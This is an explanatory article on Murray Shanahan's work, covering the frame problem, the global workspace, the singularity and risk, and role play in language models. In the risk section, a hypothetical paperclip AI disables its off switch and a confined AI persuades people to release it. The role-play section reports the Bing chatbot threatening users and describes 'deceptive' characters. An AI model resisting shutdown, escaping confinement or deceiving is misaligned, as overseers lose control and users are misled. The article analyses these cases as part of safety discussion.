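# Murray Shanahan on the Singularity, Role Play in Language Models and Conscious Exotica

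## From symbolic logic to embodied minds: Shanahan's career and working ideas

Murray Shanahan researches artificial intelligence (AI) and writes about the philosophy of mind. Imperial College London's *Biography* lists him as Professor of Cognitive Robotics there and as a principal research scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. His publications cover logic, robotics, neuroscience and machine learning. General readers may know *The Technological Singularity* (2015), his book on superhuman AI. In more recent papers, he asks how people should talk about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and whether the vocabulary of consciousness could ever apply to them.

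Shanahan writes in *Biography* that he graduated in computer science from Imperial in 1984 and obtained his PhD from Cambridge in 1988. He then held research posts at Imperial and at Queen Mary & Westfield College in London before returning to Imperial as a lecturer, and he became a full professor there in 2006. He joined DeepMind in 2017 and kept his chair part-time. Until about 2000 he worked in symbolic AI, in which programs reason by drawing inferences from sentences in a formal language. He then turned to the brain and to embodiment, which means having a body through which an agent perceives and acts in a world it shares with others. Much of his work in both periods addresses the problem of how a mind with a great deal of knowledge finds the small part that matters now.

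### The frame problem in logic

Shanahan first met that difficulty as a technical problem. In 1969 John McCarthy and Pat Hayes, two pioneers of logic-based AI, noticed that it is easy to state in logic what an action changes, but very laborious to list everything it leaves unchanged. This is the frame problem. Shanahan's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Frame Problem*, illustrates it with two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. Suppose a red object is in the house, and a robot paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that there is now a blue object in the garden, but the two rules establish only that the object is in the garden, because they don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour.

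The obvious repair is to add "frame axioms", statements such as "moving an object does not change its colour", but a programmer needs a great many of them. M actions and N changeable facts make M × N pairs, and most actions leave most facts unchanged. A household robot with 50 actions and 100 changeable facts has 5,000 such pairs. If each action changes two facts, the programmer needs 4,900 frame axioms in addition to the 100 statements that describe changes.

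Ideally, one would instead write a single rule, which Shanahan calls the common sense law of inertia: a fact stays as it was unless there is reason to think otherwise. Classical logic cannot express this rule, because the rule has an open-ended list of exceptions and adding a premise in classical logic never removes a conclusion. If the robot moves an object into a pot of paint, the object changes colour, and a program that learns about the pot has to be able to withdraw its earlier conclusion that the colour would stay the same.

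Shanahan's solution uses the event calculus, a formalism that Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986. The version that Shanahan sets out in *The Event Calculus Explained* works with actions, time points and "fluents", facts that can change over time. One of its central axioms reads:

HoldsAt(f, t2) ← Happens(a, t1) ∧ Initiates(a, f, t1) ∧ t1 < t2 ∧ ¬Clipped(t1, f, t2)

Fact f holds at time t2 if an action a brought it about at an earlier time t1 and no event ended ("clipped") it in between. A second axiom covers facts that held from the start. These axioms handle persistence, so the programmer lists only which actions start or end which facts, and which events occur.

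The axioms are not enough by themselves. In a standard test case, the Yale shooting scenario, somebody loads a gun, sneezes and then shoots. The victim should die, but nothing in the formulas prevents a sneeze from unloading the gun, so the logic also allows a story in which the victim lives. Shanahan rules this out with circumscription, McCarthy's technique for making a predicate true in as few cases as the premises permit. He applies it separately to the list of effects, to assume that actions have no other effects, and to the list of events, to assume that nothing else happened. The gun then stays loaded through the sneeze. Keeping the two lists apart is the key step. In earlier attempts to formalise inertia, the logic accepted stories containing changes that nobody had reason to expect, a problem that Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published in 1987.

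In the household example, the 4,900 statements are no longer needed. Shanahan's 1997 book *Solving the Frame Problem*, subtitled "a mathematical investigation of the common sense law of inertia", explains the approach in full. The approach also handles simultaneous actions, indirect effects and continuous change. Shanahan later called the technical problem "more-or-less solved", crediting other solutions as well as his own, including Raymond Reiter's.

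In robotics papers from 1996 and 1997, listed in *Murray Shanahan's Publications*, Shanahan treated perception as abduction, or inference from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. In this theory, a robot interprets its sensor readings by finding an arrangement of objects that would account for them, allowing for noise in its sensors and motors.

### The philosophers' version and the global workspace

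Philosophers took the frame problem to be a broader problem than one about axioms. Daniel Dennett illustrated this in 1984 with a story about a robot that has to fetch an object from a room where a bomb will soon go off. The object and the bomb are on the same wagon. The robot pulls the wagon out, fails to notice that the bomb comes too, and is blown up. Its designers build a second robot that works out every consequence of an action before acting. It is still proving facts about the wagon's wheels when the bomb explodes. A third robot, told to ignore irrelevant consequences, is blown up while listing the thousands it has decided to ignore.

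Telling the robot to consider only what is relevant does not help much, because relevance depends on the task. Taking a cup from a cupboard matters to a tea-making robot because the cup can now be filled with tea, and to a cleaning robot because the shelf underneath is now bare. A designer could write rules for which facts matter in which context, but the robot would then need rules for recognising the context, and Hubert Dreyfus saw an infinite regress in this. Jerry Fodor went further and concluded that computation probably could not explain the mind's central processes at all, because anything a person knows might turn out to be relevant when they reason by analogy, so the relevant facts cannot be limited in advance.

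Shanahan and Bernard Baars, the psychologist who originated global workspace theory, answered Fodor in two stages in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem* (2005). They first argued that a large store of knowledge is not an obstacle in itself, because searching a well-ordered tree of n items takes a number of steps proportional to log₂ n, which is about 30 for a billion items. This answers the claim that there is too much to search, but Shanahan admits in his encyclopedia entry that a harder problem remains. He notes that a search engine can instantly find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but the puzzle is how a mind works out that it should be looking for bananas and mandolins.

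They propose replacing the one central process that does the choosing with a global workspace, an architecture in which many specialist processes run in parallel, each handling its own kind of information. These processes compete for access to a shared workspace, and the system broadcasts the winner's message back to all of them. That message changes what each specialist has to work on, and a new competition follows. Repeating this cycle produces a single train of thought from a great deal of parallel work.

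A person might look at an inkblot and see an elephant. In the account that Shanahan and Baars attribute to Fodor, a central process checks whether the blot is a face, then whether it is a butterfly, and so on. In the workspace account, a specialist process for elephant-like shapes is always running. A blot of the right shape activates it strongly, it wins the competition for access to the workspace, and "elephant" becomes available to memory, language and everything else. Shanahan and Baars suggest that one way to build this could be for each specialist to compute a score for its own relevance, and for the one with the highest score to get access.

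Shanahan and Baars offered two kinds of support, brain-imaging studies and computer models of analogy. The imaging studies had found that a word seen without awareness activates mainly local visual areas, while the same word seen consciously also activates parietal and frontal regions. This fits the theory's claim that conscious information is the information the brain broadcasts, but it has little bearing on relevance. The computer models are more pertinent. In LISA, the model they judged most psychologically realistic, long-term memory responds in parallel while the detailed comparison proceeds one step at a time, much as in a workspace. With enough parallel hardware, retrieval time does not grow with the size of the memory.

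This is a good reply to the worry about computing time. It seems weaker as a reply to the worry about relevance, because the specialists now have to judge what is relevant. An elephant detector only has to match a shape, but a plumbing specialist that is to contribute to a conversation about banking has to produce a high score in a situation quite unlike those it normally handles, and the 2005 paper does not explain where that score would come from. The proposal does remove the need for any one process to survey everything, which doomed Dennett's robots. Whether many local scores add up to good judgement is a question for experiment. Shanahan and Baars were similarly tentative about their most ambitious suggestion, that consciousness may be closely linked to the brain's solution to the frame problem.

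### Rehearsing an action before taking it

In *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace*, Shanahan (2006) added an inner loop to predict the results of actions, which a workspace does not do by itself. In the ordinary outer loop, a robot's camera image prompts a movement, which produces a new image. In the inner loop, the robot does not make the movement. Instead, a network that has learned what usually follows such a movement supplies the expected image, and the system processes it much as it would a real one. Shanahan likens the inner loop to imagination.

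Two other components, which he modelled on parts of the brain, connect the rehearsal to behaviour. An analogue of the amygdala rates the expected image as good or bad. An analogue of the basal ganglia selects the action with the highest "salience", or urgency, but blocks it until its salience passes a threshold.

The demonstration used a simulated two-wheeled robot and three coloured cylinders. The robot faced the green cylinder, with the red one to its right and the blue one to its left, both out of view. Training had given it a preference for turning right when it saw green, and a purely reactive robot would have done so. The veto held the turn back while the inner loop produced an image of the red cylinder. This image activated the "punish" neurons, the salience of turning right fell, and turning left became the candidate action. Rehearsing the left turn produced an image of the blue cylinder,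 which activated the "reward" neurons and raised the salience of turning left enough to lift the veto, and the robot turned left. This took 23 processing cycles, or about 17 seconds on a desktop computer of the time.

Shanahan designed the set-up to resemble a 1949 experiment by Edward Tolman and Henry Gleitman. Their rats found food in the boxes at both ends of a T-shaped maze and later received a shock in one of them. To avoid that box on the next run, a rat at the junction apparently has to anticipate where each turn leads.

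The robot's success was modest. The network had almost 40,000 artificial neurons, but a training script had supplied every association it needed, including what each turn would reveal and that red was bad. The run is evidence that a workspace and an inner loop can work together, but not that a robot could acquire them by itself or use them in a messy environment. Shanahan listed other weaknesses, such as a very crude ability to backtrack, and he kept the word "conscious" in scare quotes because the robot's world and behaviour were so poor. He added that the quotes might be harder to justify for a humanoid robot that had 100,000 cortical regions instead of six and lived in a natural environment.

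### Brain networks and "Embodiment and the Inner Life"

If brains contain something like a global workspace, their wiring should let information get from any region to any other in a few steps, and it should include hubs where information converges and then fans out again. Shanahan calls these hubs the connective core. Other researchers had found one in the human brain, and he wanted to know whether it was peculiar to mammals. Birds are a useful test because some are clever and their brains are laid out very differently. As Shanahan recounts in *Brain Dynamics and Connectivity*, he and a team of bird neuroanatomists combined scattered anatomical studies into a connection map of the pigeon brain, which they published in 2013. The pigeon brain also had a connective core, as the theory predicted, which included the hippocampus and a region comparable in function to the mammalian prefrontal cortex.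 This wiring would permit broadcast, but it doesn't establish that broadcast occurs, let alone that pigeons are conscious.

He also studied how activity moves through such a network. Rhythms in some brain regions synchronize for a while, then drift apart as other regions synchronize, a pattern called metastability. He suggested that each temporary grouping could correspond to one moment in the stream of consciousness. In 2010 he built a model from coupled oscillators, which are mathematical units that each repeat a cycle. The model produced metastability when he connected the oscillators in tightly linked clusters with a few long-range links between clusters. Later work found that the model predicts human brain-scan data well only when researchers tune it to the metastable range.

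*Embodiment and the Inner Life* (2010) combined the workspace, the inner loop, the wiring and the rhythms with a philosophical approach to consciousness that owes much to Ludwig Wittgenstein. Embodiment connects these ideas. If thinking ahead is rehearsing possible actions, then thought grows out of perceiving and acting, and the natural subjects for a science of mind are animals and robots. In *Research*, Shanahan gives this as his reason for concentrating on agents with a sensory and motor connection to a complex environment. According to his *Consciousness and Philosophy of Mind*, *Embodiment and the Inner Life* was a major influence on *Ex Machina*, the 2014 film about a programmer who has to judge whether a humanoid robot is conscious, and the writer and director Alex Garland has acknowledged this. Shanahan was the film's scientific adviser.

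### Abstraction and common sense in machine learning

A DeepMind program called DQN brought Shanahan back to AI. It learned to play Atari video games from the pixels and the score alone, using deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves through trial, error and reward. He admired its generality, but in *Deep Learning* he recalls that when he ran it in his own laboratory, it needed tens of thousands of games where a person needs a few dozen, and changing the colour or size of the objects left it facing what was in effect a new task. With his student Marta Garnelo and Kai Arulkumaran, he proposed a hybrid in *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A neural network would turn the pixels into objects and relations, and the system would use these to learn which action to take. Their prototype learned rules that a person could read, and it clearly outperformed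 DQN on a version of a simple toy game in which the objects appeared at random positions. Making the idea work at scale proved difficult because standard training methods require every part of a system to be differentiable (so that small adjustments have smoothly measurable effects), and symbols are not naturally differentiable. A 2020 architecture came closer to this goal by building the comparison of objects into the network itself.

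In *Abstraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, he and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell put analogy, or "seeing similarity", at the centre of abstraction, returning to the question he and Baars had taken up in 2005. He looked for the foundations of common sense in animals, which understand obstacles, containers and paths without language. In a 2020 paper, he, the psychologist Lucy Cheke and others recommended testing AI agents with methods from animal research. The Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition he helped to organise, had already done this by setting agents food-finding tasks in a simulated arena. His other machine-learning papers include work with Christos Kaplanis on continual learning, which aims to stop a network losing old skills as it learns new ones, and *Conditional Neural Processes* (2018), on networks that make predictions from a handful of examples.

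### The arrival of GPT-3

Then in 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a large language model (LLM) that showed a kind of abstraction Shanahan had not been looking for in such models. An LLM is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. After "The cat sat on the", it gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary, with "mat" presumably near the top. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Given a few strings that followed a pattern, GPT-3 could complete a new string in the same way. In *Large Language Models*, Shanahan writes that he would not have expected this from such a simple training objective, however large the body of text.

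A model that has had only this training is called a base model. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since both occur on the web. Fine-tuning is further training that shapes the model's behaviour, for example to make it a helpful assistant. An LLM set up to take turns in conversation with a user, such as ChatGPT, is called a dialogue agent.

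Shanahan had hoped that agents would learn abstraction by exploring a physical or simulated world. Language models, which have no bodies, acquired at least some of it from text, and he accepts that they perform impressive feats of abstraction. But he maintains that whatever grasp they have of everyday physical things has no direct grounding in perception and action.

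## Superhuman AI: "The Technological Singularity" and his views on risk

Shanahan's *The Technological Singularity* (2015), a short introduction to superhuman AI published five years before GPT-3 appeared, explores a range of scenarios without forecasting which will happen. A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI exceeds human intelligence and change outruns human understanding or control. According to *Whole brain emulation*, a reader's notes on the book, Shanahan describes it as exponential technological progress bringing such dramatic change that human affairs as we understand them today would come to an end. Intelligent machines, humans with enhanced brains, or both could cause this. According to John Wyatt's 2020 review of the book, Shanahan thought that some people wrongly gave the impression that human-level AI was just around the corner, while others wrongly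 supposed that it would never happen.

The book considers building human-level AI either by copying the brain or by engineering a mind from scratch. The choice affects how well people could understand the resulting AI and what it might do.

### Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation means copying a brain's structure in enough detail that a computer simulation of it behaves as the original would. It assumes that physical processes in the brain fully determine how a person responds to what their senses report. There are three stages:

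1. **Map.** Scan the brain at high resolution to get a blueprint of its neurons and their connections at one moment.
2. **Simulate.** Run equations for the electrical and chemical activity of every neuron. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, for example, describe how a neuron's voltage rises and falls.
3. **Embody.** Connect the simulation to a robot body or a virtual one, so that it receives sensory signals and sends out commands to move.

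Small errors in the map would eventually make the copy's behaviour diverge from the original's. Shanahan thought that if the errors were small enough, an observer would still see the copy make the same decisions as the original in the same circumstances.

As *Whole brain emulation* recounts, Shanahan was encouraged by how slow neurons are. A 3 GHz desktop computer performs more than ten million operations in the time a neuron takes to fire twice. A mouse brain has tens of millions of neurons, so simulating one would need many processors working in parallel, but Titan, the most powerful computer of 2012, already had 18,688 graphics processors. He judged that the best machines of the mid-2010s could simulate a whole mouse brain, provided that a fairly low level of physical detail was enough and somebody had a blueprint of the brain. Energy was a bigger obstacle for human-sized brains. A human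 brain runs on about 20 watts, while Tianhe-2, the most powerful computer of 2013, drew 24 megawatts, or 1.2 million times as much. He discussed neuromorphic hardware as one remedy. Its components behave like neurons, so the computer doesn't have to calculate what each neuron would do.

A working emulation of a human brain would be software, so its owners could run it on faster hardware and make copies of it. A thousand copies of one engineer, each running at ten times human speed, would do 10,000 years of engineering in a year. They would need no meals and little or no sleep. Shanahan adds that developers could simulate the effect of caffeine without its side effects and adjust many other settings to suit a task. None of these improvements requires anyone to understand how intelligence works, so he argues that once human-level AI existed, fairly conservative engineering could take it well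 beyond human performance.

Shanahan expected roughly mouse-level AI to become feasible in the near term, followed by upgrades towards human level. Progress on emulation has been slower than that suggests. The European Human Brain Project began with hopes of simulating a complete human brain by 2023 but ended that year without doing so. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites an estimate that mapping a whole mouse brain could take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and human checking of the traced connections another $7–21 billion. The article was written by someone who used to find emulation absurd but now thinks that recent breakthroughs have opened a path to a full map.

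However, a map of a brain may not be enough to emulate it. Researchers have long had the complete wiring diagram of *C. elegans*, a worm one millimetre long, but still haven't managed to emulate its brain activity. Davy Deng, a doctoral student whose work MIT's McGovern Institute describes, concludes that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. This is a problem for Shanahan's second stage that faster computers will not solve.

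### Engineering a mind from scratch

The engineered kind of AI in the book has two main abilities. It learns a model of the world from data, and it uses the model to choose actions that maximise a reward. The reward function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, as the game score did for the Atari program DQN. In the simplest case, the value of an action a is:

Expected reward(a) = Σ P(s | a) × R(s)

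P(s | a) is the model's estimate of the probability that action a leads to outcome s, and R(s) is the reward for that outcome. For each action, the system multiplies the two for every possible outcome and adds up the results, then picks the action with the highest total. Better learning improves the probability estimates, and more computing power lets the system compare more plans.

An emulated brain would start out with a person's drives and feelings, whereas an engineered system would have only its reward function and whatever behaviour served it. People would therefore find the engineered system harder to predict from their knowledge of one another. In Imperial College London's 2015 announcement of the book, Shanahan said we don't know whether human-level AI would be human-like or "an alien sort of intelligence".

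Either sort might work on AI research and design a better successor, which could then design a better one still. Shanahan thought that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence could therefore be very rapid. That depends on how the gains change from one generation to the next, which the philosopher David Chalmers discusses in *The Singularity*, his reply to 26 commentaries on an earlier paper. His argument relies on a "proportionality thesis": a given increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. Drew McDermott objected that the gains might shrink. If the first gain is 10 points and each later gain is half the one before, the total never exceeds 20. Chalmers admitted that he had no conclusive argument and that his case might depend largely on this thesis. He also pointed out that a system that could do the work of the Manhattan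 Project in one second would be far beyond us even if its methods were no cleverer than ours.

### Rewards, constraints and control

An AI that is very good at maximising a reward is dangerous if its designers have specified the reward badly. In the standard example, from Nick Bostrom, a superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. It has no malice towards people, but its reward function assigns value only to paperclips.

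Such a system would also pursue instrumental goals, which help achieve almost any final goal. Examples are acquiring resources and self-preservation. Suppose a factory AI will make 100 paperclips if left running, but there is a 20% chance that somebody will switch it off before it makes any. Its expected total is 80. If disabling the switch takes as long as making one paperclip, doing so raises the expected total to 99. The AI would therefore disable the switch even if it had no fear of death.

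One response is to confine the AI, for example by letting it answer questions but not act. Confinement would make it much less useful, and a very intelligent system might persuade somebody to let it out. Chalmers thought that someone would probably build an unconfined system eventually, so it would be better if the first one were benign.

The alternative is to shape what the AI tries to achieve. Shanahan considers building moral constraints into the reward function by giving any action that breaks one an overwhelmingly negative value, so that the AI should never choose it. He warns that this is "surprisingly difficult to implement". The designers have to define harm in a way that covers situations they have not imagined, and they have to choose the size of the penalty. If the penalty for causing harm is a million points and an action has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing it, the expected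 penalty is only 0.1 points, and the AI will take that risk for a single paperclip worth one point. If the designers make the penalty a thousand times larger, the AI may refuse to do almost anything useful, because few actions are entirely free of risk.

Shanahan nevertheless saw strong reasons to want advanced AI. He hoped it would speed up the science needed to deal with climate change, poverty and incurable diseases, and he described the singularity as both an existential threat and an existential opportunity.

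### Rights for minds that can divide

Shanahan thought that an AI that closely followed the organisation of a biological brain might have feelings as well as intelligence. Wyatt quotes his suggestion that developers could tune a designer brain to want only to work, producing "a willing intellectual slave" that many corporations would regard as the perfect employee. Shanahan also asks how such an AI would feel about the prospect of people copying it and later destroying some of the copies.

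These possibilities complicate the case for treating an AI as a person, because laws are written for people, who can't split or merge. If an AI owns a house and its operator copies it, somebody has to decide whether both copies own the house. If each copy gets a vote, anyone with enough computers can win an election. If an AI commits a crime and then merges with an innocent one, punishing the result punishes the innocent one too. Refusing rights to all such systems would be a serious wrong if they can suffer, and possibly a very large one, since copies are so easy to make. In *Consciousness In Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the website Edge, Shanahan raises the prior question of whether we should bring machine consciousness into the world at all.

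### "Satori Before Singularity"

In *Satori Before Singularity* (2012), published three years before the book, Shanahan suggested that a mind able to split and merge might lose the sense of self that makes human beings fear for their survival. "Satori" is the Zen Buddhist word for awakening. He complained that popular stories about superhuman AI offer either a benevolent machine or a psychopathic one, both human stereotypes, and he wanted to describe something else.

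His argument starts from the difference between how things seem and how they are. Infants and many animals cannot draw this distinction. A creature that can draw it can form and test hypotheses, but it can also wonder, as Descartes did, whether everything it perceives is an illusion. It may then conclude that only its own thinking is certain. Shanahan calls a creature that has had this thought "reflective". It pictures itself as a private subject cut off from the world, and it worries about questions that no evidence can settle, such as whether it would survive being uploaded to a computer. A "post-reflective" mind has confronted such questions at length and no longer finds them compelling. Shanahan finds this condition in Wittgenstein's later philosophy and in Buddhist writings, but he sees little reliable evidence that anyone has attained it, since evolution shaped human minds to protect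 the individual.

An AI need not share that inheritance. Shanahan borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher John Campbell about intelligent creatures that constantly split and fuse, and he adds stable periods long enough for a connected train of thought. These creatures could do science and doubt their senses, but they would more naturally conclude "there is thought" than Descartes's "I think, I am". Software could split and fuse more easily than animals could, because digital memories are easier to copy and join. Shanahan sees no reason to expect a post-reflective AI to reproduce or modify itself. If every superhuman AI were like this, the series of ever more intelligent successors would stop at the first step.

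The main difficulty is that intelligence need not change a system's goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The paperclip maximiser's goal concerns only paperclips. If the maximiser came to regard its self as an illusion, it wouldn't mind which copy of itself ran the factory, but it would still rank outcomes by the number of paperclips in them, and it would still have reason to stop people from shutting the factory down.

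Shanahan's partial answer is that open-ended creativity may require a particular architecture, in which many parallel processes work together on a single problem, as they do in a global workspace. He finds it natural to say that such an integrated whole can suffer, because others can thwart its purposes. He argues that a reflective being that suffers will want to be free of suffering, and will try to reach the post-reflective condition if it understands it. This gives the AI a motive to change, but it could also reduce its frustration by getting what it wants, which the paperclip maximiser would presumably prefer. Chalmers was struck that Shanahan's superintelligences held the views Shanahan found most appealing, and joked that by the same reasoning they would certainly be dualists like Chalmers himself.

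Shanahan limits the argument further by conceding that much more intelligent systems could arrive before any became post-reflective, and that powerful and destructive AIs might stay at the earlier stages forever. His definition of superhuman AI also excludes systems that are merely faster, larger or more numerous than a human-level AI, so it would not cover the thousand accelerated engineers, although they could do a great deal of damage. Shanahan argues reasonably that a superhuman mind could lack an ego, but his case that it would be safe is much weaker.

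He presented it as an attempt to broaden the discussion, not as a prediction. In a 2025 interview (Johnathan Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Murray Shanahan on AI Consciousness*), he called it "slightly bonkers". Elsewhere, Shanahan writes that he has come to see more value in it, because stories about AI in the training text can affect how language models behave.

### His public statements, 2014 to 2026

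Shanahan has usually taken a middle position on risk. In December 2014 he told the BBC that AI researchers did not consider existential risk a substantial worry, that the public worried much more, and that the right level of concern was probably in between. He thought it was a good idea for researchers to start thinking about the dangers that Stephen Hawking and others had raised. In January 2015 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which called for research on making AI robust and beneficial. That September he said that human-level AI might arrive this century and that people needed to start discussing it "even if it's decades away".

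Shanahan also led a project at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which opened in Cambridge in 2016, and joined the external advisory board of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

In 2018 he said that there was no need to panic yet, because artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across the board, would take several conceptual breakthroughs, and nobody could know when they would come. In 2020 he and his co-authors wrote that AI still lacked the common sense of a child. His 2025 interviews are more about consciousness than AI takeover. He told Bi that before asking whether we may turn a conscious AI off, we should think twice about turning one on, since it might suffer. The Google DeepMind podcast episode *Consciousness, Reasoning and the Philosophy of AI with Murray Shanahan* (2025) has segments on reasoning, anthropomorphism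 and consciousness but none on existential risk. This shows where his attention has gone, but it is not evidence that he now thinks the risk is small.

Leaders in the field now give much shorter timelines. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) summarises a January 2026 discussion in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AI with human-level cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected systems that match Nobel laureates in many fields by 2026 or 2027. Hassabis and two colleagues used the words "As we near AGI" to introduce the DeepMind Institute, Google DeepMind's collection of essays on AGI.

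Shanahan's 2018 remark that nobody could know the date has held up well, but it doesn't support the reassurance he drew from it, because an unknown date might be soon. AI systems now prove new theorems and carry out long programming projects, and it's debatable whether this took the several conceptual breakthroughs he had in mind or mostly larger models and more training. His point about common sense is harder to assess. Language models can answer many everyday questions about containers and obstacles, but the 2020 paper was about agents that have to find their way around them.

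In his 2015 book, Shanahan did not foresee the form AI would take. He associated human-like behaviour with copying the brain and expected engineered systems to be more alien. Language models are engineered systems that optimise a mathematical objective, but they learned from an enormous amount of human writing and talk very much like people.

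## How to talk about language models: next-token prediction and role play

Language models talk so much like people that words such as "knows", "believes" and "wants" come easily to anyone describing them. In 2022 Shanahan urged caution with these words and asked people to keep in mind what a language model computes. A year later, he and two co-authors proposed that people could keep using these words by applying them to a character that the model plays.

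### What a language model computes

In symbols, a language model's prediction of the next token, given the tokens w₁ to wₙ, is:

P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₙ)

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Shanahan points out that someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking the model which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human writing. This is easy to mistake for a question about history because "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to both.

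A language model gives "Burundi" a high probability after "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but this doesn't show that it knows where Burundi is. It also gives "little" a high probability after "Twinkle, twinkle", and it makes no sense to say that anyone knows that twinkle twinkle little. People who believe something about Burundi can look at a map, ask somebody and change their minds, while a model by itself has nothing outside its text to check its words against. Shanahan is happy to say that a model contains knowledge, as an encyclopedia does. He also accepts casual talk of what a chatbot "thinks", just as people say that a phone thinks it is in the car park. Nobody takes the remark about the phone literally, but many people might take talk about chatbots that way.

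Talk of belief becomes more reasonable as developers connect the model to outside sources of information. A system that can look up web pages can use them to correct its answers. A model that also takes images can describe what is in front of it, although it may say "dog" only because the picture contains a kennel. The case for talking about belief is stronger still with robots. In SayCan, a 2022 system, a language model scored possible actions for usefulness, a separate module used the robot's sensors to score their feasibility, and the two scores were multiplied. If no sponge is in sight, "pick up the sponge" might score 0.6 for usefulness but only 0.1 for feasibility, giving 0.06. "Look for a sponge", at 0.3 and 0.9, scores 0.27, so the robot does that instead. Shanahan remained cautious even here, because the model had learned language from text alone and the robot made very little use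 of it.

Shanahan found reasoning harder to judge than belief, because a valid argument is valid whatever its words refer to. He questioned whether anyone could trust a model's arguments if it produced them by imitating arguments in its training text. With Antonia Creswell, he developed selection-inference, which splits a problem into small steps. One call to a language model selects the relevant facts, another draws a conclusion from them, and the cycle repeats. He writes that the resulting chain of reasoning is faithful to the logic of the problem. His concern still applies to today's much stronger models when nobody can check the answer independently.

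### "Not just next-token predictors"

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, interpret Shanahan as saying that a language model only predicts tokens. They ask the reader to compare a system trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so prediction alone cannot explain why only the second can give instructions for whisking an egg.

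They also argue that a thing's function can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner but became a toy after children started playing with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but the company designed it to displace water and seems never to have reformulated it for lubrication, so on this view it is still only a water displacer. Language models resemble Play-Doh, because developers fine-tune them to answer questions and give advice. Third, they compare the next-token view to the "gene's-eye view" of evolution, which treats genes as the only things that selection acts on. That view leaves out how genes work together in a genome, and describing text as appearing one token at a time similarly leaves out what the model has learned about the structure of whole sentences and paragraphs.

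Shanahan replied in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) that he had never meant to be a reductionist, and he regretted some of his wording. He would now say that many tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction, rather than "reduced to" it. Following Wittgenstein, he wants to discuss how people should use the word "belief", and he makes no claim about what a model ultimately is. He says the word naturally belongs in a scene where somebody wonders whether a pot is full of water, walks over, looks in and then says something different. A simple chatbot can't do that, but each added ability, such as vision, running code or controlling a body, brings a system closer to such a scene.

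This reply settles most of the dispute, since one can accept both that a model predicts tokens and that this explains little about baseball. Some disagreement remains over fine-tuning. In 2022 Shanahan thought it only slightly skewed the distribution of text, whereas his critics think it gives the system a new function. Beyond its advice about words, the 2022 paper also claimed that a model's internal mechanisms cannot in themselves be sensitive to truth.

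Shanahan's ladder of abilities is still useful. A coding agent that runs a program, sees it fail and corrects what it said about the program is doing something quite like looking into the pot, although it deals only with files.

### Playing a character

Avoiding psychological words altogether makes for clumsy prose, and taking them literally exaggerates how human the systems are. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, a paper published in *Nature*, offered a way around this. They start from how a developer turns a base model into a chatbot:

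1. The developer writes a hidden prompt. It announces a conversation between a user and a knowledgeable, helpful AI, and gives a few sample exchanges in the format of a play script.
2. The program adds the user's message and a cue for the AI's next line.
3. The model continues the script. The likeliest continuation is something that the character described in the prompt would say.
4. The new line becomes part of the script, and so does the user's reply.

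The character can therefore change as the script grows. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users and told others that it loved them. Rejected lovers and rogue AIs are common in fiction, and when a conversation starts to read like a story about one, the model becomes more likely to produce that character's lines.

The paper adds a second metaphor because a language model, unlike an actor who studies one part in advance, does not settle on a part. The metaphor comes from "Simulators", a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer Janus, and Shanahan says the role-play account draws heavily on that post. The simulator is the model together with the procedure that samples its output, and the simulacra are the characters it produces. At any moment there is a "superposition" of simulacra, meaning a probability distribution over all the characters consistent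 with the conversation so far.

Suppose the distribution begins with 90% on a polite assistant and 10% on a jealous lover, and the next line is one the lover would be 20 times as likely as the assistant to say. The weights become 0.9 × 1 and 0.1 × 20, so the lover has 69% of the total. Further lines narrow the distribution again. Shanahan and colleagues offer the superposition as a way to describe the network's behaviour, and do not suppose that the network stores a list of characters like this.

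### Twenty questions and three kinds of falsehood

The game of 20 questions shows how a superposition differs from a fixed choice. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, then learns from its answers that the object is an animal, is larger than a person and lives in Africa. The user gives up, and the chatbot says it was thinking of an elephant. If the user regenerates that last answer, the chatbot may say "giraffe" instead. Both animals fit the earlier answers, but a player who had chosen one object at the start could not give both.

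The test can show that a chatbot hasn't made a choice, but not that it has. A chatbot that says "elephant" every time may simply give that answer a very high probability. The paper also notes that an agent could record its choice in a hidden monologue. Many current models write private reasoning before they answer, so they could play the game as a person does.

Shanahan and colleagues use the same trick of regenerating answers to separate three kinds of falsehood:

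- **Made up.** The agent has no particular answer to give, so its answers differ widely in meaning from one attempt to the next.
- **"In good faith".** The agent plays an honest character but has wrong information in its weights. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup will say, again and again, that France are the champions.
- **"Deceptive".** The agent plays a dishonest character, whose answers depend on what each listener knows. A crooked car dealer lies about the car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about its mileage to a buyer who knows only its age. One person can expose the lie by playing both buyers.

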